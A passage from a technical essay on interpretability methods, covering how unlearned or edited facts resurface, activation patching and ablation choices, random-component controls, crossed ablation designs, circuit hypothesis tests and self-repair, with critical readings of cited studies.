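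In the original model, King appeared in the middle layers for the direct question. For the two-hop question, *The Shining* appeared in layers 1 to 11 and King in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, King almost disappeared for the direct question, but the two-stage pattern remained for the two-hop question. Shah and colleagues infer that unlearning disrupts the dominant pathway through the middle layers but not the alternative pathways that multi-hop questions use.

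The analysis covers one pair of questions, chosen because unlearning had worked on the direct question and failed on the two-hop one. The paper describes the analysis as qualitative and leaves a quantitative test to others. The activations differ between the two questions, but so would the activations for any two prompts with different words. A model that has to identify the book first will also reach the author in a later layer, even if the same attention heads and MLP layers retrieve the author both times. Layers 12 to 32 also include the middle layers, so the two questions don't separate cleanly by depth.

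Patchscopes also decodes a vector by running it through layers that themselves store who wrote *The Shining*. If the vector encodes the book and the request for its author, those layers might supply the name. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *TULIP* by copying vectors into a model that was never trained on the facts. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's invented authors and another without the authors to be forgotten. The second version still predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly on its own, and it predicted all of them when given a vector copied from the first version.

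Success at the last layer is almost guaranteed, because little remains after it except the conversion to logits. The earliest layer at which the copied vector worked reliably is more informative, and it varied widely between inputs. One question about King therefore can't show that the model resolves direct questions in general in its middle layers.

Evidence also conflicts about which layers unlearning changes. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) restored activations and weights in unlearned versions of LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to find which components suppressed the knowledge. According to Lee, Kim and Jo's summary in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), unlearning changed how strongly MLP neurons fire in the final layers but left their value vectors intact. If the suppression happens that late, an answer wouldn't escape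 it just by forming in the later layers.

Shah and colleagues took their design from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), which did include an intervention. *Hopping Too Late* copied vectors from later layers back into earlier layers of the same model, which often then correctly answered two-hop questions it had failed. This supports the idea that models sometimes identify the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the second fact. Late resolution is a handicap on this account, whereas Shah and colleagues treat it as the reason an answer survives unlearning. Both could be true if unlearning damages the middle layers and the later layers hold duplicates of some facts, but neither study tests this.

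### An intervention that would decide

If surviving answers take another pathway, they should survive the removal of the usual one. To test this, researchers could:

1. Pair direct and two-hop questions that have the same answer and concern the same book.
2. Use half of the pairs to find the attention heads and MLP layers that matter most for direct questions in the original model.
3. Ablate those components in the unlearned model while it answers the two-hop questions from the other half, using only those it still gets right.

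If the pathway hypothesis is right and direct and two-hop questions use different components, ablating the components most important for direct questions should harm the original model's two-hop answers little more than ablating the same number of random components. If both types of question use the same components and unlearning only suppresses the answer for familiar wording, the two-hop answers should fail too. The reverse test would ablate the components most important for two-hop questions while the original model answers direct ones, to check whether one type of question is simply more fragile.

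Another measurement would help to show whether a fact is gone from the model or only missing from its output. Lee and colleagues copy vectors from an unlearned model into the original model, layer by layer, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. As a control, they do the same with a model that never saw the facts. At each layer, the share of the fact that unlearning has erased is

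$$\mathrm{LER}_\ell = \frac{\Delta_\ell^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_\ell^{\text{never learned}}}$$

where each $\Delta_\ell$ is a fall in log-probability, and the ratio is limited to values between 0 and 1. Their final score averages the layers that encode the fact, giving more weight to those where the control does more damage.

In one example, a model had learned to prefer answers like "I don't know" to the correct "historical fiction". At layer 11, patching vectors from the control model into the original model lowered the log-probability by 0.838, while vectors from the unlearned model lowered it by only 0.088. The ratio is 0.105, so most of the fact was still there, although a score based on the logit lens rated the same layer as fully erased. Over all the relevant layers, the erasure scores were 0.801 with the logit lens and 0.209 with patching. The control helps rule out the possibility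 that the unlearned model's vectors had little effect because the original model might repair the damage by fetching the fact again from earlier positions. If it could do that easily, vectors from the control model would have had little effect too.

In a model trained to reply "I don't know", the method's average score was 0.624 for yes/no answers but below 0.05 for names, titles and descriptions. Running the method on paired direct and two-hop questions would show whether the answer is present in both cases and from which layer. Because it copies the whole residual stream, it can't identify the components responsible, so the ablation above would still be necessary.

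### Edited facts that revert

Editing methods such as ROME replace a fact instead of removing it, but the old answer can return. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this *superficial editing*. In their example, a Llama 3 model edited to name Donald Trump as US president did so when asked directly, but answered "Joe Biden" again when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first.

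Xie and colleagues tested seven editing methods. On one set of cases with Llama 3, the old answer returned between 29% and 73% of the time, depending on the method and the kind of text they added. The test set contains only cases in which a model edited by one of three methods had already reverted, so these rates don't show how often edited models revert in general.

They then used the logit lens to examine the position just before the answer. In certain later layers, the old answer had a much higher probability in the attention output than in the attention input. In the MLP layers, its probability was consistently lower in the output than in the input. They conclude that late attention brings the old answer back.

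I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison alone. An MLP's output is added to the residual stream, so a low probability for the old answer in that output doesn't mean the MLP lowers the answer's probability in the stream. The attention "input" here is the vector before the output matrix maps it into the residual stream, so the logit lens can't sensibly decode it. It would be better to measure how much each component adds to the difference between the old answer's logit and the new one's (old minus new).

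Xie and colleagues' ablations are stronger evidence. They removed the heads whose output most favoured the old answer, in three models and with two editing methods. The old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points, and the new answer's rose by 3 to 14. The old answer remained more probable in all six combinations, so these heads account for only part of the effect. Some fall was to be expected because they chose heads that favoured the old answer, and they don't compare these figures with the effect of removing random heads.

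Another problem is that every added text names or describes the old answer, so the heads might be copying "Joe Biden" from the prompt instead of retrieving him from the weights. This fits the finding that, in the early layers, the old answer always ranked below the new one at the last token of the subject, where the standard account of recall would place a stored fact. A useful control would name someone else, such as Barack Obama. If the edited model then answered "Barack Obama" about as often as it had answered "Joe Biden", the reversion would mostly reflect copying. Blocking attention from the last position to the name in the added text would also test for copying.

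Their smaller experiment on unlearning partly avoids the problem. It used 50 questions that an unlearned model refused to answer unless an automatically optimised string was added. Removing selected directions from the output of certain attention heads lowered the old answer's probability from 54% to 29%. But they optimised the string towards the known answer, so the string itself may have helped produce it.

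### Heads for the bridge and heads for the final answer

Unlearning and editing often affect a model's answers to direct questions more than its answers to multi-hop ones. On multi-hop questions, unlearned models often still give the removed answer, and edited models often fail to use the new fact. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 XL edited with ROME gave the new fact 61.5% of the time when asked directly but answered only 12.5% of multi-hop questions that depended on it.

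To find out why, they patched components of GPT-2 Large one at a time on 100 two-hop cases. One prompt asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, which requires the model to identify Portugal and then its president. A second prompt replaces Santos with Lionel Messi, which changes both the country and the president. They ran the second prompt, restored one component's output from the first, and calculated

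$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the two possible answers. If $m$ is 4 for Santos, −2 for Messi and 1 after restoring a head (invented numbers), that head recovers half of the difference. They calculated this once for the bridge entity (Portugal or Argentina) and once for the final answer.

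Of the model's 720 heads, 54 recovered at least 1% of either difference on average:

| Type of head | Number | Median layer |
|---|---|---|
| More than twice the effect on the bridge entity | 14 | 23 |
| Similar effects on both | 31 | not reported |
| More than twice the effect on the final answer | 9 | 31 |

The eight-layer gap between the medians is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). The paper sensibly calls it a shift in depth rather than a clean separation, since most of the heads contribute to both.

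The bridge measurement uses a separate prompt about Santos's country alone, so it compares the heads that matter for a single-hop question with those that matter for a two-hop question. It doesn't show what happens inside the two-hop question, but it is more relevant to Shah and colleagues' hypothesis than their own Patchscopes analysis. The large overlap suggests that single-hop and two-hop questions rely on many of the same components, at least among the attention heads of this small model. However, the single-hop question here is about the first fact in the chain, while "Who wrote *The Shining*?" is about the last. The experiment would come much closer to the Stephen King case if it used a direct question about Portugal's head of state, which would have the same answer as the two-hop question.

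The editing results also suggest that stored facts are only part of the problem. On 1,000 cases, training only GPT-2 Large's MLP layers on the new fact gave 58.9% accuracy on direct questions and 26.0% on multi-hop questions. Training the components that patching-based scores identified for each chain gave 73.2% and 67.7%, respectively. The earlier work on editing showed that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. The comparison also gave the second method an advantage, because the prompts used to select its components contained the whole chain of facts, while the MLP-only method used no information about it.

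## Checking by intervention that a probe depends on the intended pathway

An excess drop doesn't show that the harm passes through the pathway named in the hypothesis. A decoy string might disrupt the MLP layers, for example, or attention heads that play no part in copying. Researchers can check this by intervening on the model while it processes the same inputs, in four steps:

1. Ablate the target components and see whether performance and the excess drop change as predicted.
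2. Ablate random components matched to the target, to see whether any damage of that size has the same effect.
3. Patch activations from base runs into stress runs, and from stress runs into base runs.
4. Take one family of probes for each pathway and run both families under an ablation of each pathway.

### Ablating the target

Suppose the hypothesis is that eight attention heads find the next token by matching the tokens before it. In the invented example from earlier, the logit difference was 6.0 on base prompts, 5.5 on controls and 1.5 on stress prompts, so the excess drop was 4.0. With the eight heads ablated, the three values might be 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5. The fall from 6.0 to 2.0 on base prompts suggests that the model uses these heads to copy. The excess drop is now 0.3, which suggests that the decoy lowered the logit difference mostly through these heads. If the excess drop had stayed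 near 4.0, the decoy would be acting through other components, even though the heads matter for copying.

Accuracy is a poor measure for the second comparison because of the floor effect described earlier. If the ablation reduces base accuracy to nearly zero, the excess drop disappears regardless of its cause.

The result also depends on what replaces the heads' outputs. Suppose one head adds 3.0 to the logit difference on a particular prompt and 2.0 on average over many prompts (again, invented numbers):

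- *Zero ablation* removes the full 3.0.
- *Mean ablation* leaves the average of 2.0 in place and removes only the 1.0 that is specific to this prompt.
- *Resample ablation* substitutes the head's output on another prompt. If the head copies the wrong token there and adds −3.0, the logit difference falls by 6.0.

These figures cover only the head's direct effect. Later layers can widen the disagreement, because they may never normally receive a zero output from the head. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, prefers mean ablation for this reason.

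Mean ablation has its own problems. If a head writes one of two very different vectors depending on the prompt, the average may be a vector the head never writes. The average also preserves anything the head does on every prompt in the averaging set. A head that writes the same copying signal on all copying prompts would seem useless if the average came from those prompts alone, but might seem important if it came from ordinary text.

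Resample ablation uses an output that the head actually produces on a donor prompt, but the result depends on which donor is chosen. Averaged over many random donors, its direct effect equals that of mean ablation, though the total effects can differ because later layers are nonlinear. A donor that closely matches the original prompt removes more specific information. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* gives the example "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should complete with a number greater than 73. The donor replaces 1973 with 1901, which removes that constraint and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. For the copying probe, the matched control is a good donor for the stress prompt because the two differ only in the tokens before "9pb".

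Mean ablation is a sensible default for testing whether the model depends on variation in a component's output, while a matched donor is better for testing whether it depends on one particular piece of information. A conclusion that holds only under zero ablation may reflect disruption to later layers.

### Comparing the target with random components

Removing any eight heads might harm copying a little, so removing the target heads needs to harm it more than removing random sets of eight heads from the same layers. Wang's study shows how much the choice of random set can matter.

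Wang measured how closely the directions each component writes to in the residual stream align with the directions that later components read from. This requires only the model's weights. An algorithm then grouped strongly connected heads into "communities". In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained all five of the heads with the highest induction scores. To test whether this community carries out copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat and calculated the *induction gain*:

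$$G = \text{average loss on the first block} - \text{average loss on the repeat}$$

The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. In GPT-2 small, it was 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the repeat, a gain of 12.40. Wang then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages and calculated what share of the gain disappeared.

Removing the five induction heads in GPT-2 small reduced the gain by 60.8%. For five random sets of the same size, matched by layer, the median reduction was 0.5% and the largest was 1.4%. The loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.09. This is good evidence that the model relies on these heads for copying in particular.

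The results for other models are harder to read. The two controls in this table match the whole community, not the five heads, and each figure for them is a median of five random sets:

| Model | Five induction heads | Whole community | Control matched by size and layer | Control matched by size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
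| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100% means that the repeat became harder to predict than the first block.

In Pythia-2.8B, the community looks unremarkable compared with a layer-matched control but essential compared with a size-matched one. The community holds 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers don't have enough other heads to fill the layer-matched control, so 222 of that control's heads came from the community itself. The size-matched control avoids this overlap but draws more of its heads from other layers, where heads may matter less for copying. It is the more informative control here, though both are flawed. A probe designer can avoid the problem by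 choosing a target small enough to leave plenty of spare heads in each layer.

Overlap can't explain the GPT-Neo result, because only 2 of the 32 heads in the layer-matched control came from the community. Removing almost any 32 heads seems to break copying in this model, and Wang sensibly treats this result as a caveat. It also casts doubt on the 63.7% figure for GPT-Neo's five induction heads. Wang reports random five-head controls only for GPT-2 small.

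The number of random sets matters too. Removing 24 of the other heads in GPT-2 small's community destroyed 13.5% of the gain. Five random sets of the same size destroyed a median of 5.6%, but one of them destroyed 36.1%, so the 24 heads may not be special. A target that was no different from a random set would still beat all five one time in six. At least 19 random sets are needed to reduce that chance to one in 20.

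Other heads may compensate for the five that were removed (self-repair), so the low figures for GPT-2 medium and large don't show that those five contribute nothing. In GPT-2 medium, removing the whole community still eliminated 93.4% of the gain.

Wang also found that copying depends partly on the feed-forward pathway. In GPT-2 small, averaging out the 1,000 MLP neurons most strongly connected to the induction heads removed 19.5% of the gain, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. The top 100 neurons accounted for less than 1%, so the effect is spread across many neurons.

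### Patching between base and stress runs

If the stress inputs corrupt what the target heads write, then giving those heads their outputs from a base run should repair the answer. The usual measure is *recovery*:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. The experiment with Fernando Santos and Lionel Messi in the last section used the same ratio. Here, the base run is the clean one and the stress run is the corrupted one. If $m$ is 6.0 in the base run and 1.5 in the stress run, and patching the eight heads raises the stress value to 4.2 (an invented figure), then

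$$R = \frac{4.2 - 1.5}{6.0 - 1.5} = 0.60$$

Patching in the other direction puts the heads' outputs from the stress run into the base run. If this lowers $m$ from 6.0 to 5.1, it reproduces only 0.9 of the 4.5-point gap, or 20%. The two directions can give different results when components back each other up. Restoring the target heads' base-run outputs then repairs much of the damage, but when only those heads have stress-run outputs, other components still supply the right answer. The opposite result, with little recovery and a large loss, suggests that the heads are one of several parts that all have to work.

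Recovery is unstable when the clean and corrupted values are close, since it divides by the gap between them. Averaging the numerator and the denominator over all items before dividing is safer. Tokens at the same position in the two prompts also need to have the same role. In the copying probe, the base prompt lacks the extra string, so its tenth token may have a different role from the stress prompt's tenth token. The matched control has the same length as the stress prompt, so it is usually a better source of clean activations.

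Alignment may explain a puzzling result in Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*. They took 677 maths word problems and changed either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, such as "60%" to "60 percent". They counted a *flip* when a model solved the original but not the reworded version. For 60 flips per model, they then replaced the hidden states at the positions where the prompts differed with those from the original, one layer at a time:

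| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips after changing names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips after changing number formats | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Mean layer where predictions first differ, flipped | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Mean layer where predictions first differ, not flipped | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Failures repaired by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

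The third and fourth rows come from the logit lens, so they are only correlational. In all three models, predictions for the original and reworded problems separated about two layers earlier when the answer flipped.

There is reason to doubt Han and colleagues' conclusion from the patching that failures are localised in Llama-3 but spread out in the other two models. If two prompts line up token for token, restoring every differing position in the earliest layers almost recreates the original run, so it should nearly always restore the right answer. Zero successes in 60 attempts suggests that the patched positions didn't line up or didn't cover all the differences. Changing a number's format can easily change the number of tokens, and models split numbers differently, so the problem could affect some models more than others.

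They zeroed the attention output or the MLP output of one layer at a time to separate the pathways, and checked whether the right answer returned. Removing attention in at least one layer repaired 27 of Mistral's 60 failures, and removing an MLP repaired 21. In Qwen the counts were 24 and 29. These differences of six and five problems are too small to support their description of Mistral's failures as dominated by attention and Qwen's by MLP layers. Each failure also had around 30 chances to recover, one for each layer. Since the models could solve the original problems, almost any disturbance might occasionally restore the right answer. Testing random disturbances of a similar size would show how often this happens.

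Patching hidden states replaces the residual stream, which mixes the outputs of both pathways. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) patched attention and MLP outputs separately. They paired harmful prompts with benign ones and copied outputs between the two runs at the position just before the answer. They then measured the model's scores for words typical of a refusal relative to its scores for words typical of a compliant answer. Patching either pathway, in either direction, generally moved this measure towards its value for the prompt from which the output was copied.

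They then tested whether the effect of attention passes through later MLP layers. They patched the attention outputs in a range of middle layers, which changed everything downstream, and then put the recipient's own MLP outputs back in some later layers. If attention influenced the answer only directly, or through later attention layers, this restoration should make little difference. As a control, they restored the attention outputs in the same later layers instead:

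| Model | Effect removed by restoring later MLP outputs | Effect removed by restoring later attention outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma4-12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative figure means that the restoration made the effect larger. These results support the view that attention first brings information about the request to the final position, and later MLP layers then turn much of it into evidence for one kind of answer. Weng and colleagues chose the layers on half of the prompt pairs and measured the effects on the other half to guard against the selection problem described earlier.

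The sequence isn't equally strong in every model. In the main experiment, restoring the chosen MLP layers in Qwen3.5-9B removed only 19% of the effect in one direction and 11% in the other. In Gemma4-12B, the choice of layers mattered little in one direction, where restoring the chosen layers removed 86.6% of the effect and restoring random later MLP layers removed 84.4%.

When two pathways work in sequence, ablating either can break the behaviour. A large effect from ablating one therefore can't show that a probe loads it more than the other.

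### Crossing two probe families with two interventions

A crossed design compares the pathways directly. It uses a copying probe and a recall probe, and runs each under an ablation of attention components and an ablation of MLP components. Suppose the accuracies are as follows (all invented):

| | Copying | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Attention ablated | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| MLP ablated | 0.85 | 0.25 |

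Attention ablation lowers copying by 0.55 and recall by 0.20. MLP ablation lowers copying by 0.10 and recall by 0.55. The *interaction* is the extra harm that attention ablation does to copying, minus the extra harm that MLP ablation does to copying:

$$(0.55 - 0.20) - (0.10 - 0.55) = 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.80$$

If each ablation lowered the scores on both tasks by the same amount, the interaction would be zero, even if one ablation were much stronger than the other. It would also be zero if recall were more fragile and lost, for example, 0.20 more than copying under each ablation. A large positive interaction suggests that copying depends relatively more on the ablated attention components and recall relatively more on the ablated MLP components. Either task may still use both pathways, and attention ablation does lower the recall score by 0.20 here.

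The two ablations must also do comparable general damage, because accuracy rarely falls in a straight line as damage increases. Suppose neither ablation targets a particular ability, but the attention ablation does heavy damage and the MLP ablation mild damage. Copying might survive mild damage and then collapse, while recall declines more steadily:

| | Copying | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.95 | 0.80 |
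| Mild damage | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Heavy damage | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The interaction is (0.75 − 0.50) − (0.05 − 0.30) = 0.50, even though the two ablations differ only in strength. Unequal damage can also hide a real difference. If the MLP ablation in the first example had completely destroyed the model's output, both accuracies would have dropped to zero, and the interaction would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.20.

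In the first example, attention ablation harmed copying more than MLP ablation did (0.55 against 0.10) but harmed recall less (0.20 against 0.55). This crossed pattern is hard to produce if the ablations differ only in strength, because the stronger one should then be at least as harmful on both tasks, as it is in the second example. Neuropsychologists call the pattern a *double dissociation* and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. A pathway probe should predict both the crossed pattern and a positive interaction.

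Researchers can equalise the damage by changing how many components they ablate, or by moving each output only part of the way to its average, until each ablation raises the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, such as 0.1. This measure is imperfect because predicting ordinary text takes some copying and some recall. A second measure, such as how much the model's next-word probabilities change on unrelated prompts, is a useful check.

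Removing random components of the same size doesn't guarantee comparable damage. In another experiment, Wang removed two directions from the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B, which has 2,560 dimensions. This destroyed 85.9% of the induction gain, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. But it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 9.7, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 16,000 ($e^{9.7}$). Removing the random directions had almost no effect on ordinary text. A model this badly damaged will fail at nearly everything, so the result is weak evidence about copying in particular. The evidence is stronger in GPT-2 small, where removing two directions destroyed 92.3% of the gain and raised the loss by 1.6, though that is still a lot of general damage.

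### Comparing the kinds of error

Two ablations that lower accuracy equally may cause different errors. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) used a method from research on aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage, to compare such errors. In five models with about 1 billion parameters, they set 25% to 100% of the weights to zero in a single matrix of one layer at a time. Four of the seven types of matrix belong to attention and three to the feed-forward layers. They gave the damaged models 20 prompts that asked them to describe scenes, identify words, understand sentences or repeat text. Another language model checked each of the 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms adapted from a clinical test.

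Damaging either pathway produced symptoms at a similar rate, with at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The mixture of symptoms differed more reliably. With model, layer and severity held equal, unclear meaning was 2.7 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage, and drifting off topic was 1.4 points more common. The distance between the two pathways' sets of symptom rates, each treated as a point in space, was 3.7 points (95% interval 2.5 to 5.7). It rose to 8.1 points when the whole matrix was set to zero.

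Attention damage and feed-forward damage have slightly different effects on average. Roll and colleagues summarise attention damage as mainly impairing fluency and the sounds of words. Their paired comparison doesn't fit this summary well, because false starts, a fluency symptom, were about one point more common after feed-forward damage.

To control for unequal damage, they matched each feed-forward lesion in two of the models with an attention lesion in the same layer that changed the next-word probabilities and the final hidden state by about the same amount. Across 96 pairs, the median distance between the symptom profiles was 27.2 points. This isn't comparable to the 3.7-point figure, which averages over hundreds of conditions. Each matched profile comes from only 20 prompts, so chance alone could produce a distance of roughly 30 points. Interpreting the result would require the distance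 between pairs of *attention* lesions matched in the same way. A related check suggests that this distance could be large. In one model, the profiles were 17.3 points apart when one lesion damaged an attention matrix and the other damaged feed-forward matrices, and 13.5 points apart when both damaged the same kind of matrix but with different random choices of weights.

They also repeated some of the lesions with the average weight in place of zero and got similar results. But the average weight in these matrices is close to zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same intervention. The similar results therefore don't settle the choice between zero and mean ablation discussed above. Replacing a component's *output* with its average is a different operation and can leave a large constant contribution in place.

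A stress probe can use errors for a narrower purpose than a clinical test does, which is to check whether a decoy and an ablation disrupt the same step. If a decoy works by disrupting the matching heads, partly ablating those heads on control prompts should also produce some "9pb" errors, because "9pb" is the main competing answer there. If partial ablation mostly makes the model stop early or produce tokens that aren't in the prompt, the decoy and the ablation probably disrupt different steps.

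In a 7-billion-parameter model, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after removing a matrix from a single layer. The difference between the pathways reappeared only when they damaged several layers at once. Anyone running a crossed design on a larger model may therefore need to ablate components across several layers, which makes it harder to keep the general damage low.

### Formal tests and what they reject

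*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned several of these checks into statistical tests in 2024. The tests apply to circuits, but a set of attention heads or MLP layers named in a pathway hypothesis can take a circuit's place. Each test starts from a null hypothesis and asks whether the data contradict it:

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on an input | The circuit doesn't match the model |
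| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's | The remaining model still holds information relevant to the task |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection from the circuit changes the score more than removing a random extra connection usually does | The connection is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than, say, 90% of random circuits | The circuit is unusually faithful |

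The minimality test gets its "random extra connection" by adding a random path to the circuit. Removing one of that path's connections shows how much the score changes when a connection probably doesn't matter. A fifth test, *partial necessity*, uses random circuits to measure how much the task depends on the candidate circuit.

In the first three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes when the data fail to reject that hypothesis. A small sample makes passing easier because it rarely provides enough evidence for rejection. In the sufficiency test, a circuit passes only when the data reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing harder. A researcher who reports that a circuit "passed" therefore needs to state which kind of test it was and how many examples it used.

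Passing an ideal test can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores very slightly lower on every input fails, while one that scores slightly higher on half of the inputs and far lower on the other half can pass. The independence test is easy to pass if the ablation breaks the model, because the broken model's scores then have little to do with the original's. A "circuit" containing almost the entire model would pass for the same reason, so the independence test needs to be combined with the minimality test and a check for general damage.

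The paper applied the three ideal tests to six circuits from earlier research. Two circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed all three. The induction circuit passed the tests for independence and minimality but failed the one for equivalence. A circuit for completing the documentation of computer code passed only minimality, and the circuits for indirect object identification and for comparing years passed none. The other four circuits were still far better than random parts of the model, so failing an ideal test doesn't make a circuit useless.

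For a stress probe, the comparisons with random circuits are more appropriate. The hypothesis is that the stress inputs put extra load on one pathway. For this to be true, removing the named components must change the excess drop more than removing almost any matched random set does, which a researcher can test by using the change in the excess drop as the score. The hypothesis can hold even if the named components don't reproduce the whole model or contain everything relevant to the task.

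## How far a confirmed result can be trusted

A copying probe can pass every check in the last section and still leave doubt about whether the named heads do the matching. Passing means that the decoy causes the predicted excess drop, ablating the named heads removes most of that drop, ablating random heads doesn't, and patching in the named heads' normal outputs repairs most of the answers. The strongest reason for doubt comes from *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026), in which attention heads that passed similar checks failed a more demanding one.

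### Heads that matter but don't carry the computation

Quirke used short questions of five kinds: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. Each kind includes opposing operations. A clock question, for example, asks for the time some hours after a given time or some hours before it. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Quirke looked for four properties in their attention heads:

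1. *Necessity:* zeroing the head harms one kind of question more than any other.
2. *Decodability:* a simple classifier can tell from the head's activation which kind of question or operation the prompt contains.
3. *Repair:* after zeroing the head, restoring its normal activation at the prompt's tokens undoes most of the damage.
4. *Transfer:* copying the head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question makes the model add.

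Zeroing the five heads chosen for clock questions in Qwen lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which made the answer about 6.5 times less probable. The largest fall for any other kind of question was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens. Quirke then copied this head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question, and the log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.209.

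That increase alone does not show that the operation was transferred. When the source question used the same operation as the target, so that there was no new operation to transfer, the log-probability of the source's answer rose even more, by 1.338. Candidate answers in the wrong format also became more probable. The activation seems to have carried the general content of the source prompt. This head is in the first layer, where it can read only the tokens' starting vectors, so it could carry little more than a mixture of the prompt's words.

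Other heads had almost no effect on the target prompt, or a negative one:

| Model and questions | Layer and head | Damage repaired at the prompt's tokens | Change in log-probability of the source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0, 0 | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, properties of numbers | 0, 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8, 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6, 4 | 104% | −0.02 |
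| Mistral, dates | 25, 12 | 102% | +0.001 |

In the paper's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads passed the repair test, but none transferred an operation cleanly. Quirke ran the full transfer test for only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type, and gives no margins of error for most of these figures.

A failed transfer could also mean that the method is too weak, so Quirke tried it where a portable state should exist. Quirke added a *function vector*, an average activation taken from worked examples of a task, to a Qwen prompt that left the task unspecified, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the success rate stayed at zero. Quirke also trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract. One stored the operation in a compact form, and the intervention switched the operation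 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. Results for the other two were inconclusive. Neither check involves an attention head overriding an explicit instruction in a full-size model, which the main test required, so Quirke seems right not to claim that portable states are absent.

The evidence still supports the claims that Qwen needs this head for clock questions and that it needs the head while reading the prompt, but not the claim that the head selects addition. Even a supported claim may need narrowing. Qwen's most important arithmetic head mattered almost entirely at the answer's tokens, which suggests that it contributes directly to the answer. But in a wider test, ablating it lowered exact-match accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 on other questions, so the effect wasn't specific to arithmetic.

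A stress probe often requires only the claim that the stress inputs cause failures through the named heads, and Quirke's results don't weaken that claim. A researcher who also wants to claim that the heads carry the identity of the token to copy should test this by transferring the heads' outputs between prompts. The outputs could come from a prompt whose next token should be "4kd" and be copied into a prompt that doesn't contain "4kd". If the claim is right, the model should then produce "4kd". In the control, the source prompt would contain "4kd" but have a different correct next token.

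### Self-repair can make a true hypothesis look false

When a researcher removes a component, others may compensate for it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that backup heads contributed more after important heads were ablated, and called this the Hydra effect. Other researchers saw similar backups in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification. A model can also be redundant without self-repair, because several components do the same work all along. When Llama-2-7B reasons step by step, for instance, several parallel pathways write the answer, each using a different part of the context.

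This kind of redundancy usually still shows up in the logit difference, even when accuracy stays the same, but self-repair can hide the effect in both measures. Suppose that removing head A lowers the logit difference only from 6.0 to 5.6, because head B in a later layer responds by adding 2.6 more than usual (these numbers are invented). Two further measurements would reveal the compensation:

- *Holding later components fixed.* The researcher ablates A but keeps every later component at its output from the ordinary run. The logit difference falls to 3.0, which shows A's direct contribution. The gap between 3.0 and 5.6 is the net compensation from later layers.
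- *Ablating heads together.* Removing B alone costs 0.5, and removing A and B together costs 3.5. The two separate effects add up to only 0.9, so each head matters far more when the other is missing.

Methods that score components one at a time can miss such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem.

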